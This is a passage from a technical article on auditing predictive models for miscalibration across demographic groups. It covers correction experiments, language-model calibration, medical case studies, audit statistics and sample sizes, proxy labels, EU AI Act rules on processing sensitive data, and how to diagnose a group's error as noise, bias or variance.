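| Bank marketing | Small network | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Credit card default | Small network | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| Mortgage applications | Small network | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.065 |
| Medical visits (MEPS) | Small network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.076 |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | Vision transformer | 0.022 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
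| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | DenseNet-121 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Celebrity photos (CelebA) | Vision transformer | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| Celebrity photos (CelebA) | ResNet-50 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Online comments | DistilBERT | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Amazon reviews | ResNet-56 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.047 |

On four of the five tabular datasets, correction lowered the worst group's error by 0.012 or less. Even a reduction that small could come with a loss of accuracy. On the credit card data, the algorithm that brought the error down to 0.049 also cut accuracy from 82% to 78%, about what a model would achieve by predicting that nobody defaults. Its results there are identical for all six kinds of model, which suggests that it had discarded the trained models. One of the study's settings does this by giving all the training data to the correction algorithm and starting from a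 score of 0.5 for everyone.

The mortgage data are the exception, because there the network had the highest overall error of the eleven, and correction reduced the worst group's error by almost a third without lowering accuracy. This fits the researchers' general observation that models with good overall calibration tend to be well calibrated within groups too. A team can therefore use overall calibration as a first indication of calibration within groups, but in every row of the table the worst group's error is about two to eight times the overall error.

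### What "correction did not help" means for the medical data

The MEPS results suggest that the small networks were not well calibrated in every group. The task was to predict which households make at least ten medical visits. By the more common measure, which sorts scores into ten ranges, the network's overall error was 0.022 and its worst-group error was 0.106. One correction algorithm raised the worst-group error to 0.122, and the other lowered it to 0.088. A hospital that looked only at the overall error would think its scores were off by about two percentage points, when the average gap in one group might be over ten.

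Correction can fail even when there is a real error to correct, because the algorithm has to learn the error from labelled cases. The MEPS training set has about 6,600 records. If a team sets aside a fifth of them for correction, a group that makes up 6% of the data contributes about 85 cases, spread over the whole range of scores. That is too few to estimate the error at each score precisely.

The small sample also makes the 0.106 uncertain. Of the roughly 2,200 records in the test set, about 195 are for people aged 65 to 79. If their scores were spread evenly over the ten ranges, each range would hold about 20 people, and a perfectly calibrated model would still have a measured error of about 0.07. The study reports a margin of 0.009 for the worst-group figure, but that margin reflects differences between training runs. All the runs used the same test set, so the margin leaves out most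 of this sampling error.

The study therefore can't show whether the MEPS network is badly or only slightly miscalibrated for some group. Hansen and colleagues warn readers not to infer from their results that such models are already fair.

### Larger gains on images and text

Correction helped much more often with the larger networks. The original multicalibration algorithm reduced worst-group error in five of the six experiments. The biggest gain was on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in lymph node images. The vision transformer's worst-group error fell from 0.076 to 0.018 on this dataset. The smallest group has about 760 test images, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

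Most of this gain did not require any knowledge of groups. Isotonic regression, which applies a single adjustment to everyone's scores, reduced the worst-group error to 0.031. Since a simple adjustment could have improved the transformer's predictions, training had not reached a local optimum. This may be because the researchers took or adapted the training settings for their large networks from earlier work and did not tune them for each experiment.

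The rest of the gain may come from extra information. The image datasets define groups by details the network never received, such as the hospital and the microscope slide. The share of images with a tumour ranged from 0.2% on one slide to 93% on another, so an algorithm that is given the slide can correct errors that the network could not have avoided. The theorem covers such groups only if a small network can identify the slide from the image.

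### Language models and the meaning of answers

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of language models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

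Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered directly. Small base models did about as well as large ones. Nobody had trained these models to estimate how likely their answers were to be right, so the result supports the theory that training on a proper loss can produce calibration as a by-product.

Two common practices broke calibration. Many models trained further to follow instructions, typically with reinforcement learning or a related method, were overconfident. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also broke calibration on mathematics, even in base models. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on school-level problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it might appear in only 30 of 50 samples, which gives a confidence of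 only 0.6.

The researchers argue that a model can adjust its confidence during training only if it can predict the likely distribution of its answers before writing the first word. Reasoning makes that difficult, since the answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken. They tested this by training small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

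Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models stop training before the held-out loss rises, while developers of classifiers often continue past that point because they care more about accuracy.

None of these evaluations measured calibration for social groups. A base model that is calibrated across a whole set of questions could still be overconfident on the ones about illnesses that mainly affect one group. The reassuring results are also for base models, and most people use models that have had the later training.

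### Medical models

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of miscalibrated groups. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examines the system that won a 2020 contest for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The system combines 90 trained networks. The paper applies a statistical test that searches for any miscalibrated group, including combinations of age, sex, place on the body and hospital. The test found both overestimated and underestimated risks, but the evidence of overestimation was much stronger on the contest's 10,982 test images. Of the patient details, age contributed most to the errors.

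The contest ranked entries by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless lesion. Doubling every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, so contestants had no incentive to calibrate their scores. The winners also added images from earlier contests because melanomas were rare in the 2020 training data. If melanomas were more common in those images, the scores would be too high for the 2020 patients, just as the hospital's scores would be if it counted each return five times in training.

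The study therefore doesn't show how a single network behaves after ordinary training. Dominique and colleagues trained a plain network as a baseline, but tested calibration only for the winning system and two of its component networks. They also set the tolerance to zero, so with enough data the test would detect even an error too small to matter. One component network used patient details such as age, and on the contest images age did not stand out as a cause of overestimation in that network. This hints that adding features can help, but a comparison of two networks isn't enough to establish it.

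On a second dataset of 603 images from a New York cancer centre, skin tone did not appear to be a strong factor. But only 22 of the images showed skin of the fourth type on a six-step scale from light to dark, and none showed the two darkest types, so the result provides almost no evidence about patients with dark skin.

AUROC would not have revealed the problem with age. On the contest images, the winning system scored 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients, a small difference. Many medical studies compare groups only by AUROC. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, for example, tested a tool that predicts how well nursing home residents will manage everyday activities. The study compared AUROC by age, sex and ethnicity but assessed calibration for the whole population, and it cautioned that its group comparisons were not a comprehensive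 measure of fairness.

Studies that report calibration by group often find differences. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.114 for women and 0.144 for men. The error rises from 0.096 in the youngest age band to 0.173 in the oldest. These figures come from a sample in which about half the cases had the outcome. If sampling changed how common the outcome was, the errors on ordinary patients could be quite different.

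The differences were smaller for a model that predicts deaths within 30 days among intensive care patients. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports a calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points for 895 Black patients and one of 3.0 points in the opposite direction for 1,826 patients whose race was recorded as "other" or "unknown". The researchers recommended recalibrating the model for both groups before use. If 10% of the Black patients died, chance would typically shift the observed rate by about one point, so the first gap would be surprising in a group chosen in advance. But the researchers checked many groups without adjusting for multiple comparisons, which makes one or two large gaps more likely.

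Some medical models do well. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* found that the number of events matched the predicted number almost exactly for Black, White, female and male patients. Errors within a group can cancel out in these totals, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the range of scores was still only 0.015 for Black patients, compared with 0.008 to 0.012 for the other three groups. A team could reasonably regard errors of this size as harmless for most decisions.

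A model already in use is harder to judge. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that when predictions trigger treatment, a well-calibrated model can appear to overestimate risk. Suppose 60% of patients with a score of 0.60 would return without follow-up care, and 40% would return with it. If 90% of these patients in group A receive follow-up care but only 50% in group B do, the observed return rates will be 42% and 50%. The scores then look 18 points too high for A and 10 points too high for B, although they were correct for both groups before treatment.

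### Why the studies disagree

On the MEPS data, the worst-group error varied with the base model, from 0.094 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 0.544 for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as unrelated within each outcome. Another poor performer was a support vector machine, which normally gives yes-or-no answers. Hansen and colleagues treated those answers as probabilities of 1 and 0, which made a large error almost inevitable. They also chose among versions of each tabular model by accuracy rather than loss, and a team that chose by loss might get better-calibrated networks.

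The list for MEPS has 14 groups, defined by age, region, poverty level and whether someone is white. It doesn't separate men from women or combine attributes, so a model could have underestimated the needs of older women without anyone noticing. The melanoma researchers searched across combinations of attributes, which gave them more chances to find an error. Anyone comparing two models by their worst-group error should first check that both figures come from the same list of groups.

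How much a correction appears to help can depend on the measure of error. On MEPS, the newer correction algorithm reduced a decision tree's worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when the researchers sorted scores into ten ranges, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 by the smoothed measure. The two measures usually agreed on datasets with more than 100,000 cases, although the support vector machine on the census data was an exception.

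When a group is small, researchers can too easily dismiss a real error as chance. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), which describes a model of five-year breast cancer risk, attributes uneven calibration in the smaller tumour subtypes to limited sample sizes rather than systematic bias. It also states that no group had a severely distorted calibration slope, yet it reports slopes of 0.23 for patients aged 40 to 50 and 0.29 for those aged 50 to 60. A slope of 1 indicates well-calibrated scores, and a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. The two age groups had 63 and 83 patients, of whom only about 11 and 13 had the outcome. With so few cases, the slopes are weak evidence of a fault in the model, but they give no reason to think it is well calibrated for these patients.

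## Auditing a model for miscalibrated groups

The breast cancer study had too little data on some age groups to settle whether its model was calibrated for them. A planned audit avoids this problem by working out beforehand what its data can reveal. For the hospital, an audit has seven steps:

1. Name the groups, and the harm that a wrong score would do to their members.
2. Obtain group labels, including labels for attributes that the model doesn't use.
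3. Reserve held-out data. Patients whose records helped the team choose between versions of the model don't qualify.
4. Choose a measure of calibration error.
5. Set thresholds before looking at any results: the smallest gap that would matter, and how strong the evidence for it must be.
6. Test every group on the list.
7. Report each group's size, gap and confidence interval, including the groups that look fine.

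Which errors matter most depends on the harm each causes. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, present a procedure for auditing clinical risk models and test it on synthetic data. For hospital readmission, they argue that missing a high-risk patient is worse than a false alarm, because the missed patient goes home without support, while the false alarm takes up staff time. They therefore prioritise the share of returning patients that a model misses.

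Suppose a hospital offers follow-up care to everyone with a score above 0.3. A patient with a score of 0.25 and a true risk of 0.35 misses that care, but a patient with a score of 0.70 and a true risk of 0.80 receives it anyway. A calibration audit should therefore allow the least error for scores near 0.3.

### Binned, smoothed and cumulative error

To compute binned calibration error, an auditor sorts a group's members into score ranges, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and averages the absolute gaps between score and observed rate across the ranges. The result is easy to read and shows where the scores are wrong.

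Its main weakness is that it ignores the sign of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for a group whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the scores are split into ten ranges, the measured error will typically be about 0.01 for 10,000 people, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 100. Small groups therefore look worse than large ones even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.

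Programming details can also create false gaps. Many auditors use software that sorts the cases by score and cuts the list into parts of equal size. When many cases share a score, their order in the data file can determine which part they fall into. Suppose every patient has a score of 0.4, 40% return, and the file lists the returning patients first. Four of the ten parts then contain only returning patients and the other six contain none. The measured error is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, although the model is perfectly calibrated.

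In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) found this fault in an earlier version of the study, which had reported significant calibration gaps between demographic groups in a deepfake video detector. With a corrected calculation, every confidence interval for those gaps included zero. The data covered only 70 people, so real gaps may remain. Keeping equal scores in the same range prevents the fault.

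Smoothed calibration error replaces the ranges with a moving average. At each score, it averages the prediction errors of people with similar scores, giving more weight to those whose scores are closest. This avoids separating a patient with a score of 0.299 from one with 0.301. But someone still has to choose how wide the moving average should be, or use a rule that chooses the width from the data. A wide average hides local errors, and a narrow one picks up more noise. (Despite the similar name, this is not the smooth calibration error from the loss-reduction section.)

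The cumulative measure needs neither ranges nor a width. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, recommend a version based on the Kuiper statistic, a classical test for comparing distributions. It sorts the n members of a group by score and keeps a running total of their prediction errors, divided by n:

C_j = (1/n) × sum of (y − f) over the j people with the lowest scores

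The measure D is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. It equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any interval of scores. When people have tied scores, the team should add all of them to the total before reading it.

In the hospital's group B, 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.20 return, which is 20 more than predicted, so the total rises to 20/200 = 0.10. Another 20 unexpected returns among those with a score of 0.60 raise it to 0.20, which is D. For the over-75s in the first section, the total rises to 0.075 and then falls back to 0, because the low scores are too low and the high scores too high. D is 0.075, while the binned error is 0.15. The cumulative measure detects errors that cancel in the average, but it understates errors that change direction. A team can use it to test for miscalibration, then use bins to describe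 any miscalibration found.

### Separating the size of a gap from the evidence for it

To judge whether D could be due to chance, we compare it with the standard deviation of the final total in a perfectly calibrated group:

σ = √(sum of f(1 − f)) / n

In such a group, D averages at most about 1.6σ, and in large samples it exceeds 2.5σ at most about 5% of the time. The table gives D and D/σ for the hospital's two groups and two invented groups. In the invented groups, every score is too low by the same amount and f(1 − f) averages 0.20.

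| Group | People | D | σ | D/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group A | 800 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 3.2 |
| Hospital group B | 200 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 6.3 |
| Very large group, scores one point too low | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 7.1 |
| Very small group, scores ten points too low | 40 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 1.4 |

The very large group has the smallest gap but the strongest evidence of one. The very small group has a gap large enough to affect care, but 40 people are too few to establish that it is real. A single number can't show both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence for it, so an audit report should give them separately.

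Many multicalibration measures are simply the largest error in any group, with no allowance for the noise. Guy and colleagues tested this approach with models that predict whether a Californian household owns a tablet computer. They had data on 134,094 households and kept a quarter of them for testing. They generated up to 1,000 groups, some with as few as ten members, then applied one adjustment to everyone's scores and measured the error again.

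| Measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| D for all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Largest D in any group, scaled by noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest D in any group, unscaled | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The unscaled measure rose even though the adjustment made the model much better calibrated and slightly more accurate. The groups it picked out were tiny, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected D of about 0.2 in them. Across 72 combinations of data, model and correction method, the unscaled value was rarely more than a few times its expected value under perfect calibration. Guy and colleagues conclude that the unscaled measure is mostly noise and "completely useless".

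Their scaled measure multiplies each group's D/σ by the σ of the whole population and takes the largest result. After the adjustment, D for all households was no larger than chance would produce, but the worst group's D was about six times that group's σ. In large groups, even the largest of 1,000 such ratios would rarely exceed 4.4 by chance. The model therefore probably still had errors within groups that the overall check did not reveal.

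Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is poorly calibrated overall, the scaled measure mainly reflects the largest groups and can understate a serious error in a small one. A team with particular groups to protect should therefore check each group's result as well as the maximum.

### How many people an audit needs

Take one cell of an audit, meaning one group in one score range, and suppose that 30% of people in it have the outcome. The number of people needed to detect a gap between score and observed rate is roughly

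n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / gap²

Here p is the base rate, 0.3. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). For a gap of 0.05, n is 2.80² × 0.21/0.0025, or about 660 people.

An audit of 20 groups in ten score ranges has 200 cells. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten cells would produce false alarms even for a perfectly calibrated model. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to 3.66 and the required sample size to about 1,700 people per cell.

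| Gap to detect | One test | 20 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 165 | 315 | 425 |
| 0.05 | 660 | 1,250 | 1,700 |
| 0.02 | 4,100 | 7,800 | 10,600 |

With 1,700 people in each of ten ranges, a group needs 17,000 members in the held-out data. If the group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital needs 340,000 held-out patients, which few hospitals have.

The team can reduce this number by running fewer tests. Testing only the average error of each of the 20 groups requires about 1,250 members per group, or 25,000 patients in total if a group makes up 5% of them, but it misses errors that cancel out. The cumulative measure also needs only one test per group, and it can detect some errors that cancel out. It requires at most about 1,500 members per group to detect an error of five points at every score. The team can also use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, as Roy and colleagues did.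 It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps instead of the chance of any false alarm, so it is less strict when several gaps are real.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients in a cell with a base rate of 0.3, and the scores there are five points too low. A single test has about a 19% chance of detecting the gap, and correcting for 200 tests lowers that chance to about 0.5%. The audit would almost certainly find no significant gap, but that result would not show whether the model is fair to these patients.

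Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. Using synthetic data on 16 diseases and 15 attributes, such as insurance status and housing, they counted how many diseases showed a significant difference in error rates for each attribute. The count had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the difference, and 0.78 with that size divided by the smallest difference the data could reliably detect. Significance therefore depended heavily on how much data each comparison had.

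They also showed that an audit can fail if it examines the wrong features. The part of their procedure meant to identify the cause of a disparity classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and gave no warning.

A confidence interval shows when there is too little evidence to judge a group's calibration. Suppose the team decides in advance that a gap of 0.05 matters, and then observes a gap of 0.01. With 660 patients, the 95% interval runs from about −0.025 to 0.045, so the team can rule out a gap of 0.05. With 100 patients, it runs from −0.08 to 0.10, and the result is inconclusive. The team should clear a group only if the whole interval lies within the threshold. If it tests many groups, it should widen the intervals to account for the number of tests.

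### Searching for groups that nobody named

A list of groups reflects what the team thought of. To look beyond the list, the team can fit a second model to the prediction errors y − f, also called residuals:

1. Split the held-out patients at random into a search set and a confirmation set.
2. In the search set, train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict y − f from the features, the score and any attributes that the original model didn't use.
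3. Pick out the groups for which the second model predicts the largest errors.
4. Measure the calibration of these groups in the confirmation set.

If the original model is multicalibrated for every group that the second model can describe, the second model has nothing to learn, and its predictions on new patients will be no better than chance. If the second model finds a group whose scores are wrong on average, correcting those scores would lower the loss, by the loss-reduction lemma. Including the score in step 2 lets the search find errors that cancel out between low and high scores.

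Step 4 needs fresh data because a search will always find some group that looks miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is checked on 1,000 separate groups of 100 patients, each with a base rate of 0.3. By chance alone, the worst group will appear to be off by about 16 percentage points. Among new patients from the same group, the expected gap is zero. Confirmation also requires fewer tests than the search. If the search yields one group, the team needs only one test, which takes about 660 members of that group to detect an average gap of 0.05.

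Guy and colleagues generate their groups at random instead of fitting a model. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a feature, splits the group at that feature's median and keeps one half, stopping before the group becomes too small. In a smaller experiment on households in Orange County, the worst group before the adjustment was defined partly by income. The worst group afterwards was defined by language, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about telephones, and two sampling weights. Such a group may reflect a real statistical error but would be hard to explain to a patient or a regulator, so someone has to judge whether its members share a harm.

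*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that checks whether a test question is unusually hard for some group of equally able students. FairTree sorts cases by one attribute, such as age, and keeps a running total of the residuals after subtracting their overall average. If the errors don't depend on age, the total stays near zero. If the model underestimates risk for younger people, the total climbs and then falls back. When the peak is higher than chance can explain, FairTree splits the data there and repeats the search in each part. It also tests the squared residuals to find groups whose errors vary more.

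Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay marks from 1 to 4. When no group differed, it raised a false alarm in 2% to 5% of datasets. When one group among 500 essays had an average error of 0.25 marks, FairTree detected the problem 91% of the time if the group had 100 members and 32% of the time if the group had 50. SliceLine, an earlier tool that searches for groups with high loss, found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it flagged a group in 94% of the 100-essay datasets in which no group differed.

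These results are less encouraging for the hospital than they look. An error of 0.25 marks was nearly half the standard deviation of the marking errors. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 0.3, a gap of the same relative size would be about 20 percentage points. FairTree would need far more than 500 patients to find a gap of five points. When gender was correlated with essay topic but only topic affected the marks, it also flagged the wrong attribute in about a third of the simulations. A group that a search finds may therefore only be correlated with the group that has the real problem.

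### Why a search cannot certify a model

Confirming that a group is miscalibrated proves that the model has an error at least as large as the one found there. A search that finds no such group doesn't rule out an error, because a different search might have found one. In October 2026, Okoroafor proved that this problem can be unavoidable when the class of groups is too large to list.

Finding the worst group is hard because the signs of its errors are unknown. For each group, the usual multicalibration error adds up the absolute errors at every score, so an algorithm has to determine both who belongs to the worst group and whether its error at each score is positive or negative. If the signs were known, finding the group would be an ordinary fitting problem. But a model with m different scores has 2^m possible combinations of signs, so trying them all means solving 1,024 fitting problems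 for ten scores and more than a thousand trillion for 50.

Okoroafor showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can avoid this in general. For some classes of groups, even estimating the error to within a small percentage is infeasible, although fitting a member of the class to data is easy. For the same classes, an algorithm can still efficiently learn a multicalibrated predictor. Checking a finished model can therefore be harder than building a good one, which matters to a regulator or to a hospital that bought its model from someone else.

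The same paper offers two ways around the problem. With fewer than 4m fitting problems, an auditor can estimate the error to within a factor of √m, or about three for ten scores. An auditor can also measure a stricter quantity, swap multicalibration error, which allows a different worst group at each score. This takes 2m fitting problems, because the auditor can treat each score separately. The swap error is never smaller than the usual error, so if it is small, the usual error is too. But it can be much larger than the usual error, and the known method for estimating it needs more labelled cases when the class of groups is rich. For a short list of named groups, the team needs neither method because it can test each group.

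### Why raw performance gaps mislead

Many audits compare accuracy, average loss or error rates between groups instead of calibration. Calibrated scores usually produce unequal error rates when groups differ in risk, as in the COMPAS case. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that other performance measures, such as average loss, also tend to differ between such groups, even for the best possible model.

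Suppose a model gives each patient a score of 0.1 or 0.4, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in each of two groups. The average squared loss is 0.09 for patients with the lower score and 0.24 for those with the higher one. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have the lower score, the groups' average losses are 0.12 and 0.21. The second group's loss is higher only because more of its members have outcomes that are hard to predict. FairTree's test of squared residuals can flag a well-calibrated group for the same reason.

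Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that controls for such differences. The auditor reweights the whole population to match a group's mix of scores, then compares the group's average loss with the reweighted population's. In the example, the reweighted population has an average loss of 0.21, the same as the second group's, so the difference disappears. If a difference remains, people with the same score have different outcomes depending on their group. Like the sufficiency gap, this comparison misses errors that all groups share, so it supplements a calibration check but doesn't replace it.

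Reweighting by the features instead of the score tests whether group membership still helps predict the outcome once the features are known. If it does, the best model that uses only those features can be miscalibrated for the group. Pfohl and colleagues tried both comparisons on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The features explained much of the difference in performance when predicting income, but generally not when predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For enrolment, knowing people's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Without that information, enrolment rates at the same score differed across nearly all groups, although the miscalibration appeared minor.

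Both kinds of comparison can fail if the held-out data don't represent the people the model serves. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.3 and 30 of them return. The hospital's records include all 30, but only 35 of the 70 who don't return, because the other 35 never answer a follow-up call. The observed return rate is then 30 out of 65, or 46%, and correct scores look 16 points too low. If this happens in only one group, the audit will show a gap between groups that doesn't exist. Pfohl and colleagues show that an auditor can't correct for such selection without making assumptions about how it works. The team should record how each case entered the data and whether that could depend on the outcome.

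### When group labels are missing

When the records don't show who belongs to a group, as with the patients who live alone, the most reliable solution is to ask a random sample of patients whether they belong to it. If the group makes up 20% of patients, a single test for an average gap of 0.05 needs answers from about 3,300 people. If the people who decline to answer have different outcomes from those who respond, the sample has the same selection problem as the follow-up calls.

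The alternative is a proxy, which estimates group membership from other information. Auditors in the United States, for example, often estimate race from surnames and addresses. A proxy whose mistakes are random makes gaps look smaller than they are. In the earlier example, everyone has a score of 0.4, but 60% of patients who live alone return, compared with 20% of the others. If a proxy is right for 80% of each group, the patients it labels as living alone return at a rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52%. The auditor would measure a gap of 12 points between their score and their return rate, although the true gap for patients who live alone is 20.

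If the team knows how accurate the proxy is, perhaps from a small survey, it can correct for the proxy's random mistakes. For example, if two groups of equal size have opposite calibration errors and a proxy with 80% accuracy gives a measured gap of 0.12, the team divides that gap by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 to get a corrected gap of 0.20.

The correction fails when the proxy's mistakes are related to the outcome, and in that case the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose half of a minority group lives in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to the group, and the model's scores for these people are ten points too low. The other half lives elsewhere and gets scores ten points too high, so the group's true average error is zero. A proxy based on address identifies mainly the first half, so the group's scores appear about ten points too low in the audit. To detect this, a small survey has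 to compare the model's errors for members the proxy identifies with its errors for those it misses, because checking only the proxy's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### What EU law allows

Data protection law limits the collection of some group labels. In the EU, the restricted "special categories" include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The original AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, let providers of high-risk systems process these data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that rule, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

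Article 4a also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, and it extends to systems and models that are not high-risk. A hospital can therefore rely on it whether it built its model or bought it, as long as the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. All of these conditions apply:

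- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
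- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the "strictly necessary" test, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reported.

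Under the first and last conditions, a team should work out whether a proxy would be good enough before it collects data on race. An estimate of how far the proxy could distort the gap would help justify collecting the real labels. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent a hospital from simply sending these labels to an outside auditor. Because of the deletion rule, the team may have to collect the labels again for a later audit, so it should save the group-level results and their confidence intervals before it deletes the individual data.

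Article 4a permits such audits but doesn't require them of deployers or of providers whose systems are not high-risk. Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias in their data and take measures against it. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

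## Choosing between a different model, more data and more features

Suppose the hospital's audit confirms that one group's scores are too low. Błasiok and colleagues suggest changing the model's architecture, collecting more data or adding features. Each remedy addresses a different cause, so a team that chooses the wrong one can spend its whole budget without correcting the scores.

### Splitting a group's error into noise, bias and variance

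Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to look for the fault first. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same number of patients. For a given patient, let q be the true risk given their features and group, f the score from one of these models, and m the average score across all of them. The group's expected squared loss is then

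group loss = average of q(1 − q) + average of (m − q)² + average of (f − m)²

- The first term is noise, the part of the outcome that looks like chance given what the hospital records. More informative features reduce it.
- The second is bias, the error that remains when we average over training samples. It usually means that the model is too simple.
- The third is variance, the extent to which scores depend on which patients happened to be in the training sample. More data reduces it.

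Suppose every patient in group B has a true risk of 0.4, and the models' scores for them average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The group's loss is 0.24 (noise) + 0.01 (squared bias) + 0.01 (variance) = 0.26. In group A the true risk is 0.1, and the scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the loss is 0.09 + 0 + 0.0004, or about 0.09. The two losses differ by 0.17, and 0.15 of that is noise, which would remain even if every score equalled the true risk. The ten-point error in B's average score does matter, but it contributes only 0.01.

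Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have the same expected loss in both unless it uses new information or performs worse than the best possible predictor. Methods that force equal losses therefore often make predictions worse for some people.

When the model can't see which group a person belongs to, the formula can wrongly suggest that a more flexible model would help. Chen and colleagues compare each score with the best prediction for someone whose group is known. For the patients who live alone, that prediction is 0.6 and the model's score is 0.4, so the difference counts as bias, but no model can correct it without a feature that helps reveal who lives alone. A team that finds bias still has to check whether a better model could remove it using the existing features.

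### Telling the causes apart

Variance is the easiest part to measure. The team retrains the model on random resamples of the training data and checks how much the group's scores change.

A learning curve shows whether more data would help. The team trains on larger and larger samples and plots each group's loss on held-out data against the number of training cases, n. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form

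group loss ≈ αn^(−β) + δ

where α and β describe how fast the loss falls, and δ is the level it would reach with unlimited data. That level consists of noise plus any bias that data can't remove. They averaged results over 50 random splits to smooth the curves, and warn that δ is hard to estimate because the first term dominates at realistic sample sizes.

The team can look for bias by comparing two kinds of model on the same patients. Noise is the same for both, so any difference in loss that variance doesn't explain is a difference in bias.

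Noise is very hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues used two methods to estimate the lowest possible error rate for men on census income data. One put it between 10% and 19%, and the other put it below about 4%.

| What the team sees for the group | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss still falling as the sample grows, and scores that change between resamples | Variance | More cases from the group |
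| A flat curve, but a more flexible model does better on held-out data | Bias | A different model |
| A flat curve for flexible models too | Missing or poorly measured features | New features |

The 2018 case studies contain examples of each. On the income data, a random forest that didn't use gender missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. The gap between these rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, so variance accounted for much of the early gap. Extrapolating the error curves to unlimited data left a gap of about four percentage points. The researchers then looked for the people who accounted for this remaining gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, and the researchers suggested that finer job categories might help.

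A second model used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but very different prediction errors. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank with more data. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so they were an obvious group to find better features for. In a third study, of book reviews, the fitted curves suggested that more reviews of authors of the less represented gender could entirely close the gap between the genders.

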